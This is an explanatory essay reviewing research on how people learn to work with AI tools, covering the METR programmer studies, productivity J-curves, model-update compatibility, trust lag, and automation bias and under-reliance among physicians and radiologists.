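There is little evidence that inexperience with Cursor explains the slowdown, although more than half of the programmers had never used it before. Those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each programmer's first eight tasks with AI made no real difference. There was also no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. Someone who used Cursor for five hours a week would take ten weeks to reach 50 hours, and with a learning rate of 0.1 they would have made 63% of their eventual gain by then.

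The one programmer with more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI. Becker and colleagues rightly give this result little weight, because it comes from one person, who may also have become slower at working without AI. Their sample was too small to rule out gradual learning in the rest of the group.

The programmers did not learn that the tool was slowing them down, and they had no easy way to find out. Nobody does the same task twice under identical conditions, so a programmer who spends two hours on a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Some said that AI made the work feel easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

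This result applies to early 2025, but later data suggest that AI saved programmers time. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

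Neither result rules out zero, but selection bias is a bigger problem than the small sample. By this time, many programmers did not want to work without AI, and some refused to join a study that would forbid it for half of their tasks. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

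Holding back tasks in this way can hide a large benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them but make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, so they could not say how long any one task had taken. METR concludes that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that the experiment is very weak evidence of how much.

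*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis of the same data, estimates that AI saved the programmers 6% of their time overall. The saving was 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. If half of the relevant tasks and programmers were missing from the data, and those were the ones that benefited most, the overall saving might be about 20%. This adjustment is deliberately crude, and TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large contrast. Still, the contrast suggests that programmers had some idea of which tasks to give to AI, even if they misjudged how much time they would save.

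### Better users or better tools?

The programmers were using different tools by the time the result changed from 19% slower to 18% faster, so the change is not clear evidence of a learning curve. METR also measures the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that this was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. At the reported rate of doubling every 128 days, this task length would have roughly tripled in the seven months between the middle of the first experiment and the autumn of 2025.

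The returning programmers did better than the new recruits, but this is weak evidence that experience helps, because the two intervals overlap almost entirely. The recruits also worked on different and often less mature projects, and they may have used AI just as much before they joined.

A survey at Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, has a milder form of the same difficulty. Fraunhofer gave 550 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot in May 2024. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from 106 of them that winter with answers from 90 the following spring. On a scale from −3 to +3, scientists' average rating of the tool's usefulness rose from 0.42 to 1.09, and their rating of its ease of use rose from 0.74 to 1.31. The scientists may have become more skilled, but Microsoft updated the tool eight times in those months and few people answered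 both rounds, so a better product or different respondents could also explain the change.

To separate users' learning from improvements in the tool, researchers need to hold one of them constant. Anthropic in effect held the tool constant, because everyone in its sample was using Claude in the same week, but this meant comparing different people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues held users' experience constant by comparing agents who were all in their first month with the assistant. Agents who started later, on a more recent version, gained about as much as those who started earlier, so the tool had apparently not improved much. Agents also became faster during outages, when the assistant made no suggestions, so a better tool could not have been directly helping them.

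These studies suggest that what users learn, and how long it takes, depends on how fast the tool is changing. In customer support, the assistant hardly improved during the study, while the people using it gradually got better at their job. For programmers in 2025, better models probably explain most of the change, because 50 hours of practice had made no visible difference, while the models became able to do much longer tasks within months. This is a judgement from separate pieces of evidence, since neither METR experiment kept programmers on an old model to see how much they would have improved without newer ones.

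### The productivity J-curve

An organisation that adopts a useful tool may become less productive before it becomes more productive. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave an influential explanation in *The productivity J-curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major new technology also has to develop new procedures, train its staff and redesign its products. This work is an investment, like buying a machine, but most of it never appears in the accounts as an asset.

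An insurance office might have ten people who process 100 claims a week. When it adopts an AI tool, two of them spend all their time testing it, writing instructions and redesigning forms, while the other eight process 80 claims. The wage bill is the same, so measured productivity falls by 20%. But the two have been producing know-how, and if this is worth as much as the 20 missing claims, the office's actual productivity hasn't changed.

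A year later, all ten are back on claims and process 130 a week. Measured productivity is now 30% above its starting point. This time the figure overstates the gain, because part of the extra output is the return on an investment that nobody recorded. Plotted over time, the dip and the later rise look roughly like a letter J.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in US Census Bureau data on manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. The surveys covered tens of thousands of companies, according to MIT Sloan. Firms that adopted AI lost productivity at first, but the early adopters that got through these losses later grew faster on average.

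The losses were at least partly real. McElheran and colleagues found that adopters accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut workers, all of which they interpreted as signs of a costly reorganisation. A backlog of unfinished goods is a real cost regardless of how accountants measure know-how. McElheran told MIT Sloan that established firms in particular run into friction because AI requires them to change whole systems.

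The evidence comes from factories before the spread of large language models, and it does not transfer directly to chat assistants, which do not require robots. The customer-support agents had no dip in their first month. The programmers in METR's first experiment did slow down, even though they were working individually on familiar projects and did not have to reorganise a factory. Later growth also depends on a firm surviving the losses, much as the success of long-standing Claude users depends on leaving out those who quit.

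The simple learning curve has no dip, but one is easy to add. Suppose a user loses 4 hours a week to a new tool at first and will eventually save 4 hours a week, with a learning rate of 0.1. The weekly saving after *t* weeks is then 4 − 8 × exp(−0.1*t*) hours. It reaches zero after 7 weeks, when the user has lost about 12 hours. The user doesn't recover those hours until week 16. Someone who reviewed the tool after two months would see that it had only just begun to save time each week, and might well cancel it.

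The manager could instead try to reduce the dip in productivity. Users spend some of the lost hours checking output and learning where the tool fails, and these hours are the easiest to cut. Cutting them would raise measured productivity at once, because work with unnoticed errors still counts as finished.

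## What happens when the tool changes while its users are still learning it?

The J-curve describes a firm that adopts a technology once, but users of an AI tool may have to adapt to a new version every few months or more often.

### Why skilled users may put off a better tool

Economists worked out part of this problem long before chat assistants. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a worker who becomes more productive with a technology by using it. Productivity with any one technology has a limit, so in the long run the worker can keep improving only by switching to better ones. But some of the worker's expertise doesn't carry over, so each switch temporarily reduces it, and a bigger technological leap reduces it more.

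Suppose an expert produces 100 reports a month with an old tool, and a new tool would eventually allow 130. If the expert starts at 70% of the new tool's potential, they produce 91 reports in the first month. A beginner who produced 60 reports a month with the old tool and starts at half of the new tool's potential produces 65. The beginner gains 5 reports and the expert loses 9, so an expert judged on this month's output has good reason to wait. In the model, a skilled worker may never switch, and a less skilled worker who keeps switching can eventually overtake them.

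These are theoretical results. The idea that people learn this way has more direct support from *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1995), which compares a model of learning from experience with data from real activities.

The worker in the model also decides when to switch, whereas the vendor of an online AI tool often decides for its users.

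### How a more accurate tool can make a team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

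An update can reduce the software's errors yet increase the number that affect patients. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, and the doctor accepts every prediction about the elderly and catches every error about anyone else. The old version makes 50 errors, none of them about elderly patients, so the doctor catches them all. The new version makes 20 errors, all about elderly patients, so the doctor catches none.

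Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's expectations if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. Developers can't track what each user trusts, so the researchers also propose a simpler compatibility score:

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. The doctor's update would score 930/950, or about 98%. Even a score this high doesn't show whether the few new errors are in cases that users have stopped checking.

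The researchers tested the idea on online workers, who judged whether boxes were defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time and made its errors on a recognisable kind of box, such as blue squares. Workers saw the result after every box, so they could learn which kind Marvin got wrong.

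After 75 of the 150 boxes, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Teams earned more when the update only removed errors, for instance by confining them to small blue squares. When it also introduced errors on other boxes, teams did worse than they would have without an update.

The pay scheme made this result rather likely. A worker who knew exactly where Marvin failed could gain at most 15 cents from the extra accuracy over the remaining 75 boxes (0.05 × 75 × 4 cents), which is less than the cost of accepting one new error. So the experiment shows that a better tool can make a team worse when mistakes are expensive, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens at work.

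Incompatible updates were easy to produce. When Bansal and colleagues retrained simple prediction models on 5,000 examples instead of 200, the models became more accurate, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40, for predicting deaths in hospital, to 0.76.

Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they train for:

*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + λ*D*

Here *L* is the usual penalty for errors, *D* is an additional penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how much *D* counts. A moderate λ often made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but increasing compatibility further reduced accuracy more. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tailored the training to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users.

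### New errors in updated language models

Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count "negative flips", which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. In one case, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one named the howler monkey. The rate of negative flips is 1 minus Bansal's compatibility score.

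Sheng and Lu examined five updates to small, openly available models. On a standard set of short programming problems, each new version failed between 10 and 17 problems that its predecessor had solved. No predecessor had solved more than 125, so every update broke at least 8% of the working solutions. They also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer. Some helped on some tasks, but none worked reliably across tasks and updates.

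Commercial models, too, can get cases wrong that earlier versions got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared human grades of how well passages answered search queries with grades from successive models given the same instructions. Gemini Flash Lite 3.5 matched the human grades more often than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had judged correctly.

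On one test set, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with people from 56% to 36% with a single set of grading instructions, but raised it from 39% to 45% with a method that first broke each query into questions. An update could therefore undo much of the work of a user who had spent weeks finding instructions that worked well, while improving results for a colleague who writes instructions differently.

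Users also come to depend on things they never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tracks whether models meet requirements that the instructions leave unstated. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance fell in 22.9% of the combinations tested. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. A user who had always received skimmable summaries would have had no reason to request them.

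These three studies compare models, not people working with them. They measure how often an update creates an opportunity for misplaced trust, but the damage depends on how quickly users adjust. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), team performance drops after disruptive updates and recovers as users revise their expectations. The paper argues that recovery will take longer if users can't tell what has changed, which seems likely but wasn't measured.

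### How long trust can lag behind an update

A simple example gives a sense of the delay. Suppose a tool has been 95% accurate on some task, and its user knows this. An update cuts its accuracy on that task to 80%, perhaps while improving it on others. Each time the user checks an answer, their estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the truth. After *n* checked answers, the estimate in percent is:

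80 + 15 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>

After about seven checked answers, the gap between the user's estimate of the tool's accuracy and its true accuracy has halved, and the user believes the tool is about 87% accurate. If the user checks one answer in ten, this takes about 70 uses, or nearly three weeks at five uses per working day. By then the tool will have made about 14 errors, instead of the three or four it would have made before the update, and the user will probably have checked only one or two of them.

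A user who checks one answer in ten needs 22 checks, or 220 uses over about nine weeks, to close 90% of the gap between their estimate of the tool's reliability and its actual reliability. If the vendor changes the tool every month, the user's estimate may never catch up. Checking every second answer would give the user seven checks in the first 14 uses instead of the first 70.

Even this is optimistic for some users, because each checked answer is either right or wrong, not "80% right". At 80% accuracy, the chance that seven answers in a row are correct is 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21%, so about one user in five would find no errors in the first seven checks and would, if anything, become more confident. However, a single terrible mistake might destroy a user's trust immediately. This estimate assumes the one-tenth rate and that a check reveals whether the answer was right. The same lag causes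 under-reliance when an update makes the tool better.

### When the tool learns from accepted errors

Users who over-rely on a tool correct it less, which can also slow its improvement. If the updated tool gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong, a user who checks one in ten will find about 20 errors. The other 180 are recorded as accepted and make up 18% of the 980 accepted answers. If the user checked half the answers instead, the developer would receive about 100 corrections, and only 11% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

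When a developer trains the next version of a tool on suggestions that a careless user accepted, the new version learns to repeat some of the old version's mistakes. If users then trust those mistakes because they look familiar, the next round of training data will be no better.

This loop follows from how such training works, but the evidence for it is indirect. Gao (2025) points out in *Artificial or Human Intelligence?* that a tool trained on the work of skilled people will receive less novel data if those people start to rely on it. In the customer-support study, even the best agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, so a later version trained on their chats would learn partly from the assistant's own wording. Developers can avoid much of the problem by using expert corrections and independent tests instead of which suggestions users accept.

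Gao's own model is about students, but it may help explain why people who are good at correcting AI could become scarce. In the model, an AI solves problems up to a certain difficulty with probability *p*. Learning to solve one of those problems helps a student only when the AI fails, so the benefit is 1 − *p*. Raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts the benefit from 0.20 to 0.05. People who already know more than the AI have as much reason to keep learning as before, but those who know less have less reason to learn what they would need to know to correct it.

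### When people absorb the tool's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a laboratory task in which 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

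The bias grew because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained the model on accurate labels, after switching just enough of them to make 53% sad, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them sad, it classified every set as sad. If labels are random, the best way to match them is to always give the most common answer. Inconsistent feedback from users could similarly turn a slight shared prejudice into a strong one.

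A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased model. In each of 300 rounds, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. They had answered "sad" 50% of the time before using the model, but by the last block of rounds, 61% of their initial answers were "sad". They gave these answers before seeing the model's, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers. Among people who believed the model's answers came from another person, the figure rose only to 55%.

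The influence can also be good. In a second task, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. But participants thought a biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, even though the two had shifted their judgements about equally.

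Glickman and Sharot measured a bias passing from people to a model, and from the model to other people. They did not retrain the model on the answers of people it had influenced, so the claim that the bias would keep growing with each round is an extrapolation.

### Learning too fast from each other

Agreement between a tool and its users may not mean that both have learned, as a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March suggests. In the model, an organisation has a shared code of rules and accepted beliefs. Members gradually adopt the code, while the code is gradually revised to match the members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Learning stops when everybody agrees, even if some of what they agree on is false. In March's simulations, organisations whose members adopted the code slowly usually ended up knowing more, because unusual but correct beliefs survived long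 enough to be added to the code.

As a simplified example, suppose a clinic's guideline is wrong about one drug and only one clinician knows it. Each month there is a 10% chance that the clinic learns from her and corrects the guideline. If it doesn't, there is some chance that she gives in and follows the guideline, leaving nobody to correct it. If that chance is also 10%, the clinic eventually corrects the guideline 53% of the time. If it is 50%, the figure drops to 18%. The same could apply to an AI tool whose developer updates it twice a year while its users adopt its advice within weeks.

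*Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) summarises a simulation by Sturm and seven co-authors that adds machine-learning systems to an organisation of human learners. Capable systems reduced the need for people to try out new ideas. Human adjustments to the systems mostly helped, but when a system learned well from the start and people were exploring widely, more adjustment helped only up to a point and then did harm. Like March's results, these follow from the assumptions built into a simulation.

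Sturm also studied mutual learning at the asset manager Allianz Global Investors. Its traders choose among more than 190 algorithms, or programmed rules, for carrying out an order. The firm built a machine-learning system that chose algorithms itself and learned from both its own trades and the traders'. From 19 February 2021, the system also showed traders its advice on each order.

Before that date, traders' choices matched the advice the system would have given in 5.3% of trades. Afterwards they matched its advice in 34.0%, and the combined performance of traders and system showed a statistically significant improvement. Traders followed the advice less often in difficult markets, where the system had less experience. They also tried a wider range of algorithms than the system did. When Sturm's team retrained the system on those trades, some of its recommendations changed, but the study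 did not test whether the new ones were better.

March's model favours this kind of pattern, in which each side learns from the other and neither simply copies. But the study covers one firm, comparing 56 trading days before the advice with 40 after it, and different market conditions could explain some of the gain. One of the researchers worked there as a trader and helped to build the system. Perhaps more importantly, the firm scored every trade against a benchmark price, so the traders and the system could both learn from results as well as from each other.

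## How is over-reliance measured, and how common is it?

Allianz could tell whether its system's advice had paid off because it scored every trade. Most organisations know only whether their staff followed the advice. To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases with known answers, so they usually review old cases or deliberately put errors into the advice.

### Why overall agreement is a poor measure

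Take a tool that is right in 80 of 100 cases. Its user follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she agrees with it in 88 cases. That looks like a fair match for a tool with 80% accuracy, but it hides two very different rates:

- Her under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that she rejects: 4 of 80, or 5%.
- Her over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that she accepts: 12 of 20, or 60%.

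If she finds the right answer every time she overrides a wrong one, she and the tool together get 84 cases right. That is four more than the tool would get alone, even though she accepted most of its wrong answers.

She is user B in the table below. All three users agree with the tool in 88 cases.

| User | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Cases right |
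|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 0% | 40% | 92 |
| B | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 5% | 60% | 84 |
| C | 68 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 15% | 100% | 68 |

User C overrides the tool only when it is right, and does worse than someone who never overrides it at all.

The over-reliance rate is hard to estimate for a good tool because it depends only on the cases the tool gets wrong. Estimating a rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 wrong answers. A tool that errs in 5% of cases produces that many in roughly 1,800 cases, and somebody has to know the right answer to each. Many experimenters therefore plant errors, which makes errors far more common than they would be at work.

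A user who accepts a wrong answer from an AI tool might have made the same mistake without it, so the tool doesn't necessarily cause the error. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts only cases in which the user's own answer differs from the tool's, and defines the reliance level as the share of these in which the user goes with the tool. To measure it, researchers need the user's answer before the tool's advice appears.

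When answers are numbers, researchers can also calculate the *weight of advice*:

(final answer − first answer) / (tool's answer − first answer)

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments, in which the most common measure of over-reliance is how often people agree with wrong advice. Several other measures also appear, including the weight people give to advice. For example, a doctor who puts the chance of cancer at 30%, sees the tool's estimate of 90% and settles on 54% has moved 24 of the 60 percentage points toward the tool's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.4.

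Over-reliance is harder to measure with language models. As Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, so there may be no single answer to accept or reject. Reviewers at Penda, for example, recorded that clinicians "partly" adopted some harmful advice, which doesn't fit a simple over-reliance rate.

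### A bias or a reasonable bet?

A user can have a high over-reliance rate without doing anything wrong. Someone who would get 60 of the 100 cases right alone, and who cannot tell which of the tool's answers are bad, does best by accepting all of them. Their over-reliance rate is then 100%, but they get 80 cases right instead of 60.

Guo and colleagues propose a stricter benchmark that allows for this. They compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the user's own answer and the tool's answer, knows how often each is right in cases of that kind, and chooses the one more likely to be right.

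Suppose that a user and a tool disagree in 30 cases, and exactly one of them is right each time. In 20 routine cases, the tool is right 18 times and the user twice. In 10 unusual cases, the tool is right 3 times and the user 7 times. Always following the tool gives 21 right answers. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool only in the routine cases and gets 18 + 7 = 25. They still accept two wrong answers from the tool, because they had no information that would have justified rejecting them.

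Now suppose that the real user follows the tool in 25 of the 30 disagreements and gets 22 right. Anyone who follows it that often must do so in at least five unusual cases, so the best score they can expect is 23. The user therefore falls three short of the ideal, for two different reasons:

- *Reliance loss* is the part that comes from following the tool too often or too rarely: 25 − 23 = 2.
- *Discrimination loss* is the part that comes from following it in the wrong cases: 23 − 22 = 1.

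Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the two sources could add, which here is 25 − 21 = 4. This gives losses of 50% and 25%.

Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an earlier experiment, also led by Bansal, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their accuracy very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so telling people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

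To use this benchmark, researchers have to estimate what a perfectly informed person could have worked out. The main estimates by Guo and colleagues are upper limits, although a more cautious method supported the same conclusions. The benchmark's ideal decision-maker also knows where the tool tends to fail, which new users have not yet learned. Their discrimination loss may therefore come from this lack of knowledge, and experience could reduce it.

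### The flight-simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic measurement of automation bias in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help.

Skitka's project report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

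Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce (errors of omission), compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (errors of commission). One student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided students. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 occasions when the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 when it failed. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that failed about 20 times in 100, they would have done no better than the unaided students.

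The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. They still over-relied on it, which is a good reason not to measure reliance by asking people how much they trust a tool. However, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

These were real failures by the standard of an ideal decision-maker, because the right answer was on the same screen. But looking at the gauges took attention away from the joystick, so some lapses may have been a sensible way to limit effort. The error counts also don't show whether students failed to look or looked and followed the aid anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong. The weak form resembles complacency, and a reminder to look might fix it. The strong form needs a different remedy because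 the person has already seen the contrary evidence.

Experience flying real aircraft did not protect people from such errors. Aviation Today describes a related simulation in which nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots said the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose one.

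### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that applied the method of planted errors to language models. The trial's 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

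Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

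These averages understate the effect of the errors on the cases that contained them. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the rest were unaffected, the errors lowered scores among those who consulted it by about 40 points on each of those three cases.

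This is strong evidence that bad advice can mislead trained physicians even when they are free to ignore it. It is weaker evidence of bias in the strict sense, because anyone who gives advice any weight, even an ideal decision-maker, will do worse when the advice is wrong. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), both groups had ChatGPT, so the results compare flawed advice with good advice and do not show whether physicians would have done better with none.

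A separate trial with 60 physicians in Pakistan who were trained to use AI suggests that following the tool often made sense. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports average scores of 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they would have gained by following it more. The cases and physicians may have differed between the trials, so these results don't show that even the flawed advice was better than none. But physicians who know that a tool is usually far more accurate than they are have a good reason to accept an answer they find odd.

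Physicians have difficulty knowing which AI answers to doubt. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three other language models, scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. The ratings probably reduced what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, although the trial summary does not separate the two kinds of loss.

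An older trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 participants was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who lacked it. The large gain in Pakistan shows that such under-reliance is not inevitable, though the two trials differed in the physicians, their training and the model.

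### From experiments to practice

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in all. Eleven of the experiments were in health care, five in national security, and most of the rest in areas such as finance, public administration and recruitment.

In some medical studies, wrong suggestions from software made doctors much less accurate. Among 30 physicians reading electrocardiograms, accuracy fell from about 85% to 42% for cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% for the others. Among 27 radiologists reading mammograms, it fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on their experience.

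The mammogram figures come from conditions that favoured over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that there was no real AI system. The researchers made up the suggestions, making the first ten correct to establish the supposed AI's credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Clinics would probably soon stop using a real product with that error rate.

Other experiments in the review found no automation bias. In one, people deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts followed an algorithm mainly when its advice matched their stereotypes, such as when it gave a low score to a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name. Two more studies found that people favoured advice confirming what they already believed. Such users will accept some wrong advice and reject some right advice, so telling them to be more sceptical of AI in general would not address the cause.

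The review can't show what share of users over-rely at work. Romeo and Conti included only studies about automation bias or over-reliance, and researchers tend to study these problems where they expect to find them.

Figures from practice are scarcer and mostly lower. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases. As a result, one patient in ten received unnecessary medication. At Penda, clinicians fully adopted 22% of the potentially harmful advice and at least partly adopted 58%. Errors in real use may be easier to spot than those a researcher writes to be plausible, but reviewers of old records can also miss the most convincing errors.

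Patients' exposure to accepted errors also depends on how often the tool is wrong. Penda's clinicians at least partly adopted harmful advice in 67 of the 1,469 reviewed visits, or 4.6%. If a better version gave harmful advice in 2% of visits and clinicians adopted 90% of it, the figure would fall to 1.8%. Clinicians would be adopting a much larger share of the harmful advice they received, even though this would happen in far fewer visits.

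### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz found the opposite problem when they gave more than 225 radiologists an AI tool for reading chest X-rays. The tool, trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays, estimated how likely a disease was. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring said the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet access to it did not improve their accuracy on average.

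The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's, but less than they should have, which the economists call AI neglect. Seeing the AI's estimate made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident, especially when it was confident that a disease was absent, but less accurate when it was uncertain.

The second result comes partly from double-counting. Suppose that one patient in ten has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that a certain shadow on an X-ray multiplies those odds by nine, making the probability 50%. If the AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow, it will also be 50%, and the radiologist has learned nothing new. A radiologist who treats the estimate as independent evidence multiplies the odds by nine again and arrives at 90%. One who gives it half that weight multiplies them by three (the square root of nine) and still arrives at 75%, so a radiologist can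 neglect the AI and be misled by it in the same case.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found that participants held on to their first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate. A theoretical paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), works out what double-counting implies for the design of human-AI teams. Depending on how capable the AI is and how much its information overlaps with the person's, the pair can do better than either alone, the person can do worse with the AI's help, or the AI can be good enough that it should decide by itself. A tool that looks for what radiologists usually miss could therefore help them more than a more accurate one that looks for the same things they do.

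Radiologists followed bad advice on mammograms and neglected good advice on chest X-rays, but these findings can be consistent because the two studies measured reliance differently. The doctor who moved from 30% to 54% gave the tool's estimate of 90% a weight of 0.4. If the tool's record justified a weight of 0.8, she should have moved to 78%, so she under-relied on it. But if she diagnoses cancer at anything above 50% and the patient turns out to be healthy, a study of wrong advice will count her as over-reliant. Studies that look only at wrong advice cannot detect under-reliance.

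### What decides which error appears

The stakes affect how much reliance is sensible. If a right answer gains *g* and a wrong one costs *c*, and checking is not an option, it pays to accept advice only when its chance of being right is above:

*c* / (*g* + *c*)

In the experiment with the AI called Marvin, workers gained 4 cents for a right answer and lost 16 for a wrong one, so accepting its advice was worthwhile only if it was more than 80% likely to be right. With equal gains and losses, the threshold would have been 50%. Advice that is right 70% of the time would therefore be worth accepting with equal stakes, but not with the stakes in the experiment.

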